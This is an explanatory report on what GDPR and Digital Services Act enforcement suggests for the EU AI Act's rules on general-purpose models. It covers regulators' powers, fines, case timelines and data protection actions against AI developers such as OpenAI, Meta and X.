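# What GDPR and Digital Services Act enforcement predicts for the AI Act

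## Who enforces the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act are European Union laws that impose duties on technology companies and others, with fines for breaches. The GDPR covers personal data and has applied since 2018. The DSA covers online services and has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. The AI Act covers artificial intelligence, and one of its chapters deals with general-purpose AI models, the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic build. The duties in that chapter began in August 2025. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission (the EU's executive) gained the power to investigate and fine companies that breach them.

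By early December 2026 the Commission had gone no further than sending its first requests for information under that chapter. Predictions about enforcement therefore have to draw on the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, under which European regulators have spent years investigating large technology companies.

### The GDPR

The GDPR limits what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, and gives those people rights over it, such as the right to see it or have it deleted. It binds private companies and most public bodies. It also binds companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour, according to *General data protection regulation (GDPR)*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The law therefore covers a very large number of organisations, from dentists' surgeries to Google. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and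 it began to apply, fines included, on 25 May 2018.

National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. The regulation (full text on EUR-Lex) requires them to act with "complete independence" and forbids them to take instructions from anybody. When a company handles data across borders, the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment leads the case, and the company deals only with that lead authority. This arrangement is called the one-stop shop. The other national authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decision, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which they all sit, settles any remaining disputes. Many of the largest American technology companies have their main EU establishment in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is their lead authority.

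The GDPR has two tiers of fines. The maximum is €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide turnover (total sales) in the preceding year, whichever is higher, for breaching the law's basic principles, people's rights over their data, the rules on sending data abroad or an authority's order. For most organisational duties, such as keeping records and securing data, the maximum is €10 million or 2%. An authority can also order a company to stop processing data altogether, which would harm some businesses more than a fine.

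### The Digital Services Act

The DSA sets rules on how online services handle illegal content, advertising and complaints, among other things, with stricter rules for bigger services. The strictest apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population, and that the European Commission has designated as "very large online platforms" or "very large online search engines". Here, "very large platforms" means both. They have four months from designation to comply, and they leave the category once their user numbers have stayed below the threshold for a full year, according to the Commission's *DSA* page on these services.

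A very large platform must assess the "systemic risks" its service creates, for instance to elections, public health or children, and take measures to reduce them. It must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance at least once a year. It must also give researchers access to some of its data and keep a public archive of the advertisements it runs.

The Commission made its first 19 designations on 25 April 2023, so the duties and the risk of a fine began for most of these services that August. Smaller services came under the general rules in February 2024.

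Under the DSA, national regulators called digital services coordinators supervise smaller services. Only the Commission can enforce the systemic-risk duties of very large platforms (Loyens & Loeff, *The Commission takes the lead*). The highest fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and Article 74 sets no fixed sum as an alternative (Prighter, *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*).

### The AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its chapter on general-purpose AI models binds providers, the companies that put such models on the EU market. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds a rule of thumb that a model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic) and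 it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

All providers of general-purpose AI models must document them, though providers of open-source models may be exempt from some of this. Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can also decide to add a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and can adjust the threshold as technology changes. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, and notify the Commission while a model is still in development. They can show compliance by following the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice or by other adequate means.

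The DSA and the AI Act set quite different tests for which companies are supervised most closely. A platform enters the DSA's top class by gaining users, so it has had time to grow by then, while a model can enter the AI Act's top class before it has any users.

The Commission enforces this chapter through its AI Office. The duties began on 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the powers cover any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The same maximum applies whether a company breaches its duties intentionally or negligently,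 ignores an information request, or refuses the Commission access to its model.

| | GDPR | DSA (very large platforms) | AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties began | 25 May 2018 | August 2023 for most of the first 19 services | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines possible from | 25 May 2018 | August 2023 for the same services | 2 August 2026 |
| Who runs a large case | Lead national authority | Commission | Commission, through the AI Office |
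| Highest fine | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Where a company appeals | National courts | EU courts | EU courts |

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fines are €400 million under the GDPR, €600 million under the DSA and €300 million under the AI Act. The fixed sums of €20 million in the GDPR and €15 million in the AI Act matter only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, where they exceed 4% and 3% of turnover respectively. The largest developers are above that threshold, but a developer with a very capable model and few sales could fall below it.

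### National authorities or the Commission

The biggest design difference between the three laws is who handles the big cases. Under the GDPR, a cross-border case goes to the national authority in the country where the company has chosen to put its headquarters. The Commission handles cases involving very large platforms under the DSA and general-purpose models under the AI Act.

In July 2026, the European Commission's list of very large platforms covered 25 services and gave Ireland as the home country for 16 of them, including all of Google's and Meta's. If the DSA had copied the GDPR by giving the lead to the home country's regulator, an Irish regulator would have led on nearly two thirds of the list.

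Centralisation removes one source of delay, the negotiation between national authorities over a draft decision. It also changes who decides which cases to bring. Under the GDPR, anybody may complain to an authority, which must investigate to the extent appropriate, and a complainant who hears nothing for three months can go to court. Outsiders complain to the Commission too, but the DSA and the AI Act let it decide whether to open proceedings. It also has far fewer companies to watch. The strictest part of the DSA covers 25 services, and the Commission says only "a handful of companies" develop models with systemic risk.

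The Commission lacks the independence that the GDPR requires of national authorities. It is a political body that also proposes EU laws and conducts EU trade policy, sometimes with the governments of the countries where these companies are based.

### The steps of a Commission case

The European Commission describes its DSA powers as similar to its antitrust powers, and its DSA cases proceed in much the same way. The case against AliExpress, the Chinese-owned marketplace, is a useful example because it ended in both of the usual ways.

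The AliExpress case started with a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers that the Commission can send as a simple request or a binding decision. AliExpress received one in November 2023 and another in January 2024. A request does not imply an accusation, and many lead to no further action. By July 2026, for example, the Commission had sent three to Amazon's store and gone no further. Requests can still have an effect. *Enforcing the Digital Services Act* (Polona Car, 2024), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes how LinkedIn announced changes to its targeted advertising after receiving one.

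If the answers do not satisfy the Commission, it can open formal proceedings, as it did against AliExpress on 14 March 2024. The Commission then names the breaches it suspects and investigates them in depth, but it still has not found that the company broke the law.

The Commission then issues preliminary findings, in which it provisionally concludes that the company has broken the law. AliExpress received these on 18 June 2025. At this stage the company can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of the national coordinators.

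The company can then commit to specific changes. If the Commission makes those commitments legally binding, it closes all or part of the case without a fine. Steve Peers, a law professor at Royal Holloway, calls this "in effect, a settlement". The Commission accepted commitments from AliExpress on some points the same day it issued preliminary findings on others.

The alternative is a non-compliance decision, which states the breach and usually imposes a fine. AliExpress received one on 20 July 2026, with a fine of €550 million. This was the third such fine under the DSA, after those against X (€120 million in December 2025) and Temu (€200 million in May 2026).

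A fined company still has to end the breach, and under the DSA it must submit an action plan showing how. IAPP's *European Commission fines X 120M euros for DSA violations* reports that X had 60 business days to explain how it would fix its account verification scheme and 90 days for its other breaches. The board of coordinators then had a month to review the plan, and the Commission had another month to rule on it. If the company fails to act, the Commission can add periodic penalty payments.

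The company can also appeal to the EU courts. Amazon and Zalando went to court before being fined under the Digital Services Act, to challenge their designation as very large online platforms.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure for AI Act cases. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before its enforcement powers began. The sequence is similar to the DSA's. A provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence, and can see the Commission's file only after receiving those findings. As under the DSA, the provider can offer commitments, and the Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks them or if the model's risks change significantly.

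In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, up to keeping a model off the market. It can do this when a breach is apparent at first sight and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers.

The AI Act sets a minimum time for the provider's reply but no maximum for the Commission's investigation. The only outer limit is a limitation period, which requires the Commission to impose any fine within five years of the conduct, or of its end if the conduct continued. Every request for information or other investigative step restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, and time during which a court is reviewing the decision does not count. On appeal, the Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or raise the fine.

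### When a record predicts

The average length of a GDPR case, or the average DSA fine as a share of turnover, can be applied to AI developers only if the conditions that produced it also exist under the AI Act.

The reason a GDPR case took so long affects what it predicts for the AI Act. If a case took four years because national authorities were arguing with each other, it is a poor guide to the AI Office, which has no peer authorities to argue with. If it took four years because the company raised objections and fought over documents, a well-funded AI developer can do the same, and four years is a fair guess. If the regulator had too few investigators, the forecast depends on how many the AI Office has.

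In *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, Zenner and Koomen (2026) blame weak EU digital enforcement on fragmentation between regulators, chronic lack of resources and political interference. The AI Act's design directly addresses only fragmentation. Putting the Commission in charge does not by itself add staff, and it may expose cases to more political pressure because of the Commission's other responsibilities. Enforcement may also be weak because some violations are hard to prove. It is fairly easy to show that a platform has no searchable archive of advertisements, but much harder to show that a company's assessment of its own risks was inadequate. The AI Act's requirements for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are closer to the second case.

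The DSA is the closer precedent for the AI Act because it has the same enforcer and almost the same procedure, but it has led to only three fines. The GDPR has a much longer record but a different enforcement system. For both laws, it is useful to establish what caused each delay, fine and reversal, and whether the same cause applies to the AI Office.

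## Why have cross-border GDPR cases taken so long?

Three of the best-known GDPR cases against technology companies, all led by Ireland's DPC, each took at least two years and eight months to decide, and the longest took four years and seven months. In each case, most of the delay came before the DPC sent a draft decision to the other national authorities, so disagreements between regulators account for less than half of it.

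### How a cross-border case works

A cross-border case often starts with a complaint. People can complain to the authority in their own country, and if another authority leads on that company under Article 56 of the GDPR, the complaint goes there. The authority that first received it becomes a "concerned" authority and passes messages between the complainant and the lead authority. Of the cross-border complaints on which the Data Protection Commission has led since May 2018, 67% came through another authority and the rest came directly, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). National authorities follow a separate procedure to identify the lead and concerned authorities, and they did so 1,173 times in 2025, according to the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

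The lead authority then investigates. In Ireland, a large case takes the form of a statutory inquiry, which the DPC can open in response to a complaint or on its own initiative. The DPC questions the company, often in several rounds, then writes provisional findings and lets the company respond. The GDPR sets no time limit for this work and only requires the lead authority to submit a draft decision "without delay".

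Deadlines begin when the lead authority sends its draft to the concerned authorities under Article 60. They have four weeks to lodge a "relevant and reasoned objection" to its finding on whether the company broke the law or to the action it proposes. If they object, the lead authority must either change its draft to satisfy them or refer the dispute to the EDPB, but the GDPR sets no deadline for the referral.

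The EDPB settles the dispute under Article 65, on a timetable laid out in its *Binding Decision 1/2023 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2023). Once the file is complete, the EDPB has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, and its chair can add a second month for a complex case. If it still hasn't decided, it has two more weeks to do so by a simple majority. The lead authority then has a month to adopt a final decision that follows the ruling, even if it disagrees.

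### Three cases

The "forced consent" complaints date from 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. An Austrian user complained about Facebook and a Belgian user about Instagram, both with the help of noyb, a privacy group chaired by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. Meta had told users to click "I accept" on new terms of service or lose access. In Meta's view, accepting the terms created a contract, and it had to process people's data for personalised advertising to perform it. The complainants argued that Meta was forcing people to consent.

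The DPC's draft decisions, which the law firm DAC Beachcroft dates to 2021, found that Meta had not told users clearly what legal basis it relied on, but accepted that a contract could in principle justify the advertising. Ten of the 47 concerned authorities objected. On 5 December 2022 the EDPB overruled the DPC on the contract point and told it to raise the fines. The DPC adopted its final decisions on 31 December, fining Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, according to its *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*.

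The cases took four years and seven months from complaint to decision. If the drafts date from 2021, the DPC had the complaints for at least two years and seven months before the other authorities could object, and resolving the disagreement took at least another 11 months.

The second case concerned Meta's transfers of Facebook users' data to the United States, after a July 2020 judgment of the EU's top court had put their legality in doubt. The DPC moved quickly at first, opening the inquiry on 28 August 2020 with a preliminary draft decision, which usually comes much later. Meta went to court within two weeks, and the Irish High Court did not dismiss its challenge until May 2021. The EDPB's decision gives the dates of almost every later step. The DPC adopted its final decision on 12 May 2023 (Data Protection Commission, 2023). The case took 987 days, or about two years and eight months.

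| Stage of the Meta transfer case | Dates | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the inquiry and Meta's court challenge | 28 August 2020 to 14 May 2021 | 259 | 26% |
| Submissions, revised preliminary draft and draft decision | 14 May 2021 to 6 July 2022 | 418 | 42% |
| Objections and attempts to agree | 6 July 2022 to 19 January 2023 | 197 | 20% |
| EDPB dispute resolution | 19 January to 13 April 2023 | 84 | 9% |
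| Final decision | 13 April to 12 May 2023 | 29 | 3% |

The other authorities received the draft only after 677 days. None disputed the DPC's finding that the transfers were illegal. Austria, Germany, Spain and France objected to the remedies because they wanted a fine and an order covering data that Meta had already transferred. The EDPB agreed that Meta should pay a fine, and the DPC set it at €1.2 billion.

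Counting from the opening of the inquiry somewhat understates the delay. Schrems first complained about Facebook's transfers in June 2013, under the law that preceded the GDPR, so he waited almost ten years for a decision on the subject. When it came, the DPC was still handling his own complaint in a separate inquiry.

The third case concerned TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China. The DPC opened it in September 2021 and decided it three years and seven months later, on 30 April 2025, with fines totalling €530 million. The other authorities agreed to the draft decision and the case did not go to the EDPB, so disagreement between regulators explains almost none of the delay.

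TikTok had also misinformed the DPC about one of the most basic questions in the inquiry, where it stored European data. It maintained that staff in China could view the data remotely but that none of it was stored there. In April 2025, more than three years into the inquiry, it told the DPC that some of the data had been on Chinese servers, a problem it had discovered in February. The DPC decided the case on remote access alone and opened another inquiry in July 2025 to deal with storage.

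### The overall record

Most cross-border cases are much smaller than these. By November 2023, national authorities had registered almost 2,400 entries in the EDPB's case system, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). Lead authorities had issued around 1,500 draft decisions, 990 of which had led to final decisions finding an infringement. The pace has since increased. The EDPB counted 414 new cross-border cases and 572 final decisions in 2025. A law firm's summary, McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, gives 350 new cases for 2024.

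Ireland's figures are less encouraging. The DPC has received 2,189 cross-border complaints since 2018 and is the lead authority for 1,927 of them. It had concluded 1,519 of those, or 79%, by the end of 2025. A year earlier the figure was 82%, according to *Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The DPC concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, up from 145 in 2024, but it received 315 new ones, so its backlog grew by more than 100.

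It also had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of 2025. During the year it issued seven final decisions through the Article 60 procedure. At that rate, it would need more than seven years to clear the 53. The pace may pick up, since it issued 88 provisional decisions in cross-border cases.

Very few complaints end in a fine. The DPC concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, and 163 of them ended in an amicable resolution, in which the complainant accepts what the company offers. Only six ended in a formal decision, none with a fine. Two of those decisions found no infringement and four issued reprimands, one with an order to change policies. The €530 million TikTok fine came from a large-scale inquiry.

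Nobody publishes the exact share of EU complaints that lead to a fine. The European Commission counted more than 6,680 fines by late 2023 and over 100,000 complaints a year. If complaints had come in at that rate since May 2018, there would have been roughly one fine for every 80 complaints. Even this overstates a complainant's odds, because some of the fines came from the roughly 20,000 investigations that authorities started themselves. But many complaints are about an unanswered email or a late copy of somebody's data, and a fine would be an odd way to resolve them.

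Formal disputes between authorities are rarer still. By the time of the Commission's report, the EDPB had adopted nine binding decisions under the dispute procedure, fewer than one for every 150 draft decisions. In all nine, it told the lead authority to change its draft. Eight of the drafts were Irish, one each on Twitter and TikTok and two each on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The other was a French draft about the hotel group Accor.

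### Is Ireland too lenient?

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group in Dublin, has called Ireland the bottleneck of GDPR enforcement against big technology companies. In 2023, noyb took Ireland's DPC to court, alleging that it had failed to investigate parts of the complaints against Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. *Meta ordered to suspend Facebook EU data flows* (2023), an article on the technology blog TECH-WAY, accused the DPC of routinely under-enforcing the GDPR against the most powerful platforms. It added that this also slows cases down, because other authorities then object to the DPC's draft decisions.

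The usual explanation for such leniency is that these companies bring Ireland jobs and tax revenue. A regulator in that position might go easy on them without being told to.

The DPC responds that it had a legal disagreement with some of its peers and lost part of it. It points out that 37 of the 47 concerned authorities did not object in the "forced consent" cases, and that the EDPB rejected many of the others' objections. The DPC still considered personalised advertising to be part of users' bargain with Facebook. It has also imposed the largest fines. In 2024, the Commission calculated that Ireland had imposed €2.8 billion of the roughly €4.2 billion in GDPR fines across Europe, and by the end of 2025 the DPC's own total was €4.04 billion. The critics can fairly reply that €1.2 billion of this came from a case in which the DPC's draft had proposed no fine.

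The courts have not clearly vindicated either side. noyb withdrew its lawsuit in January 2025 and agreed to pay part of the DPC's costs. Less than two weeks later, the DPC lost its own case against the EDPB, which had ordered it in December 2022 to investigate how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp handled especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The DPC had sued, arguing that the EDPB had no power to do this. The EU's General Court ruled that other authorities can object to the scope of an investigation, and that the EDPB can then make the lead authority widen it. By then, the legal fight over whether to investigate had lasted about two years.

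Eight of the nine corrections went against the DPC, but it also leads an unusual number of the cases that other regulators care most about. It would be fairer to compare how often draft decisions from Ireland and from other countries draw objections, but the Commission's report does not break the figures down that way. Some of the conflict also depends on which authority is objecting. German authorities raised 101 of the 289 objections in the report. Only 15% of those ended in consensus, while Poland's authority reached consensus on all of its objections.

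The DPC has also been slow in cases against Irish public bodies, which suggests that its delays are not a form of leniency toward foreign technology companies. The City of Dublin Education and Training Board notified the DPC of a data breach in November 2018, and the DPC decided the case in June 2025, with a fine of €125,000. That took six years and seven months, longer than any of the three cases above. Maynooth University waited six years for a decision on a breach it had also reported in November 2018.

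A case about a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore has been even slower. The DPC opened its inquiry in October 2019 and finished its inquiry reports in March 2021, but did not send the health service a draft decision until December 2025. These cases were domestic, so the DPC had no foreign regulators to consult and no multinational to protect.

These cases are the best evidence that much of the delay comes from the DPC's own process, particularly the step between investigating and deciding. The one-stop shop may also have contributed. It brought Ireland several of the largest privacy cases in Europe, which may have occupied staff who would otherwise have written decisions about hospitals and universities.

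### Money, complaints and lawyers

Data protection authorities told the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency that too few resources and gaps in technical and legal expertise were the main limits on their enforcement. Only five said they had enough staff. The DPC had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29.1 million for the year. The TikTok fine was 18 times that budget, but fines go to the Irish treasury, not to the DPC.

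The DPC has nevertheless grown faster than any other authority, increasing its staff by 79% between 2020 and 2024. It also issues more cross-border decisions than before, but the TikTok inquiry ran through most of that expansion and still took three years and seven months. Extra staff probably do more to increase the number of cases an authority can run at once than to shorten a single case, whose length depends on how long each round of questions and answers takes.

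The volume of complaints makes the shortage worse because authorities cannot ignore them. Several authorities told the Fundamental Rights Agency that most of the complaints they receive are trivial or unfounded, and that handling them leaves too little time for investigations of their own. The DPC received 16,160 new cases in 2025, up 45% from the year before, while its budget rose by about €1 million. It reports that many people now use AI to write their complaints, which increases the number of complaints and makes the paperwork longer.

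However, the volume of complaints only weakly explains why the big inquiries take so long. The median complaint in Ireland took three months, one of the shortest times in the EU. The DPC also has separate teams for large-scale inquiries, so complaints and inquiries share a budget more than they share staff.

Lawyers favour the explanation that national procedures differ. MediaLaws' *New EU Procedural Rules for Cross-Border Cases* lists this first among the reasons for slow cases. Each country has its own rules on what counts as a valid complaint, when a complainant can comment, and what an authority must do before it can act. Until a recent amendment to Irish law, for instance, the DPC needed a full statutory inquiry even to issue a reprimand. Authorities can also investigate together in "joint operations", but by late 2023 they had started only five, which they blamed on differences in procedure.

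Such differences cause friction, but they cannot explain why the Tullamore case has taken six years under a single country's rules, or why the TikTok case was so slow when all the authorities agreed. The EDPB adopted no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, which it sees as a sign of growing consensus. If so, cases are still taking a long time even though disputes between authorities have largely stopped.

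Companies are responsible for some of the delay. Meta's court challenge to the transfer inquiry lasted 246 days, a quarter of the case's length. Schrems also sued the DPC during that period, though he settled within about three months. After the High Court's ruling, Meta made five written submissions to the DPC, some in response to submissions by Schrems. Each was a legitimate use of Meta's right to a hearing but added weeks to the case.

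Meta has since used the same tactic in another case. In 2018, a user asked Meta for data that Facebook's download tools did not provide, and complained to the DPC when Meta refused. The DPC issued a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, around seven years later, and Meta challenged it in court that December. Companies also appeal against final decisions, but this delays when they pay and change their behaviour more than it delays the DPC's decisions.

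Cross-border cases have also taken long because some stages have no legal deadline. The Meta transfer case had three stages with a legal time limit, and the authorities met all three limits. The concerned authorities had lodged their objections by 3 August 2022, exactly four weeks after receiving the draft. The EDPB took two months after the file was complete, and the DPC adopted its final decision 29 days after the EDPB's ruling. Together these stages took 116 days, or 12% of the total, and the other 88% was spent on stages with no limit.

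A deadline doesn't add investigators, and work that must finish in a month tends to be easier to schedule anyway. Still, the difference in speed between steps with and without deadlines is large. For example, after Meta's last submission on the objections, the DPC took 11 weeks to refer the dispute to the EDPB. Once the file was complete, the EDPB decided the dispute in less time than that.

Of these causes, only disagreement between national authorities is specific to the GDPR's design. The Meta transfer case took 677 days, or about one year and ten months, before the draft went to the other authorities. A central enforcer such as the Commission would avoid much of the 310 days that followed.

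### Deadlines from 2027

The EU has now set time limits for cross-border GDPR cases in Regulation (EU) 2025/2518. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted it on 26 November 2025, as Pingen reports in *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* (2026). It came into force on 1 January 2026, but authorities do not have to apply it until 2 April 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *Cross border processing complaints* (2025).

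The regulation gives all authorities the same test for whether a complaint is admissible, so the Irish authority should no longer reject as inadmissible a complaint that the Austrian one would accept. It also lets authorities resolve simple complaints early, without the full procedure. Parliament wanted all the authorities in a case to have access to a shared electronic file, according to its *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*. That access should let them raise concerns before the lead authority has spent years on a draft.

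Under the deal that Parliament and the Council announced in June 2025, a cross-border GDPR investigation should take no more than 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. The limit is 12 months when the authorities use a simpler form of cooperation.

If an investigation ends when the lead authority sends out its draft, the Meta transfer inquiry took about 22 months. That would have exceeded the ordinary limit but met the extended one. Without Meta's court challenge, the inquiry would have taken about 14 months and met both. The "forced consent" and TikTok drafts would have missed both limits.

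Setting deadlines amounts to an admission that "without delay" did not work. *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, says the old model led to "systematic failings". The new limits are still generous. They allow 27 months for a complex investigation, plus time for objections and any dispute, so a case could take about three years without missing a deadline. Even so, they are stricter than the AI Act, which sets no time limit on the Commission's investigations.

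The regulation's effects will also take time to appear. Matheson notes that it applies only to cross-border cases lodged or opened after 2 April 2027. The 53 cross-border inquiries that the DPC had open at the end of 2025 will therefore continue under the old rules, as will the one in Tullamore. An ordinary 15-month investigation that starts in April 2027 would be due in July 2028.

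## What have data protection authorities done about AI developers?

Data protection authorities have got several AI developers to change how they handle Europeans' data, usually within weeks, by issuing urgent orders, going to court or negotiating before a launch. Their full infringement cases have achieved much less. The Italian authority took 19 months to impose the only fine over the launch of ChatGPT, €15 million against OpenAI, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026.

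### Italy's order against ChatGPT

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so it had no lead authority and each national regulator could act on its own territory. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

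The Garante used Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which allows a temporary limit or ban on processing. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to explain how it was complying. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate. On 11 April the Garante set its terms. In a press release, *ChatGPT*, it promised to suspend the limit if OpenAI met them by 30 April.

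ChatGPT was back in Italy by the end of the month. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI promised to make its privacy policy and opt-out form easier to find, and that it offered EU citizens a new form for refusing the use of their data in training. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) adds that OpenAI introduced an age check. But the Garante had told OpenAI to run an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May 2023, and later found that it had not done so.

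### The €15 million fine

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned. It opened formal proceedings in January 2024, heard OpenAI in April, adopted its decision on 2 November and announced it on 20 December. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach, had started training its models without first identifying a legal basis, had told people too little about what it did with their data, and had launched without age checks. It also found that OpenAI had not run the required campaign. Besides the fine, it ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

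OpenAI's appeal automatically suspended the campaign, and in March 2025 the Rome court suspended the fine in return for a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the court annulled the whole decision.

OpenAI raised ten grounds of appeal, but Tribunale di Roma (2026) ruled on only one, the Garante's competence. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the bug, and on 15 February 2024 the DPC recognised it as the company's EU establishment. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion to hold that a new lead authority takes over a pending case at any point before the final decision. The Garante should therefore have sent its file to Dublin more than eight months before it fined OpenAI.

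The Garante had sent Ireland only the part of its file on breaches it considered still under way. It kept the breaches that had ended before February 2024, while there was still no lead authority. The court found no legal basis for this split. It also objected that judges would have to examine the substance of each breach just to work out which authority was competent. It noted that other authorities investigating OpenAI had handed their files to Ireland.

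Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the ruling may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at launch. The court took the case away from Italy but did not explain how Ireland could have authority over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. Christakis and Monga doubt that Ireland could have that authority, and suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

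If they are right, a foreign company could launch across Europe, wait until a regulator was close to fining it, and then open an office in Dublin. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* calls this a playbook for every non-EU provider, which seems somewhat overstated, because each company can do it only once, and OpenAI and other major developers have already set up in Europe. The ruling also comes from a single first-instance judge, and as of June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation. The AI Act has no equivalent gap for general-purpose models, because only the Commission enforces the rules for them.

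The other national investigations have produced even less. In 2023 the Spanish, Polish and French authorities and several German ones opened cases on ChatGPT, and the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate them. The task force's May 2024 report contained only preliminary views. By March 2026 no authority except the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. The Cross-Border Data Forum article recounts a call shortly after the Italian fine in which an official from another country said that country's decision on OpenAI was ready and about to come out.

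### Ireland's dealings with Meta and X

In 2024 Meta planned to train its language models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. In June, after intensive talks with the DPC, it agreed to pause the plan in Europe. The DPC used the pause to ask the EDPB for an opinion on how the GDPR applies to AI models, and the EDPB adopted one in December. Meanwhile, Meta improved its notices and objection form, and added measures to strip identifying details from the data and filter its models' output.

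Meta resumed its plan to train AI on European users' posts in May 2025. The same month, in urgent proceedings, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer association's request to block the training. The court found that Meta could rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that does not require users' consent. The Cross-Border Data Forum article says that Meta's final conditions were very different from its first proposal. Meta was still able to use the posts, but after a delay of almost a year and with a better way for European users to object.

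X was less cooperative. It had been using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI, since 7 May 2024. When talks failed, the DPC went to the Irish High Court under section 134 of the Data Protection Act, which covers urgent requests to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing. No lead authority had done this before, according to the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On 8 August, X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August.

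The judge, Ms Justice Reynolds, agreed that the matter was urgent. According to remarks published by the Data Protection Commission (2024), X had brought in protective measures only months after it started processing the posts, and had not extended them to all users at once. The case ended on 4 September, when X made its undertaking permanent. The Journal reported that X also undertook to delete the data.

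The DPC secured this undertaking quickly, but its scope was narrow. It covered 12 weeks of posts, and the announced terms did not require X to withdraw any model it had already trained on them. Seven months later, on 11 April 2025, the DPC opened a full inquiry into whether training Grok on public posts was lawful and transparent (Data Protection Commission, 2025).

The Data Protection Commission opened a second Grok inquiry in February 2026, after reports that X users could prompt the chatbot to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The inquiry will examine, among other things, whether X assessed the risks beforehand and built data protection into the product (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The European Commission has also investigated Grok under the DSA. Italy's data protection authority issued a formal warning about deepfakes, but addressed it to users of services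 such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff (Garante Privacy, 2026).

By early December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) had announced no decision in either Grok inquiry. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2024* mentions another inquiry, begun in September 2024, into one of Google's AI models. The DPC's list of 2025 decisions does not include one from that inquiry.

The DPC objected to X's use of data again in November 2026, this time over Grok Bot, an AI agent. X had been training models on information about other people that the agent picked up while working for its users. The DPC asked X to stop and X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

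### Talks before launch

Most of the work that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) does with AI developers happens before there is anything to investigate. Companies can bring it a planned product, and a supervision unit separate from its inquiry teams comments on the risks. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the DPC calls this a "quasi-regulatory sandbox" and stresses that it is voluntary. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that the unit dealt with around 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. Transparency was an issue in 72% of its decisions. Some companies had reasons for saying little, such as the risk that fraudsters might learn to evade a system built to detect them.

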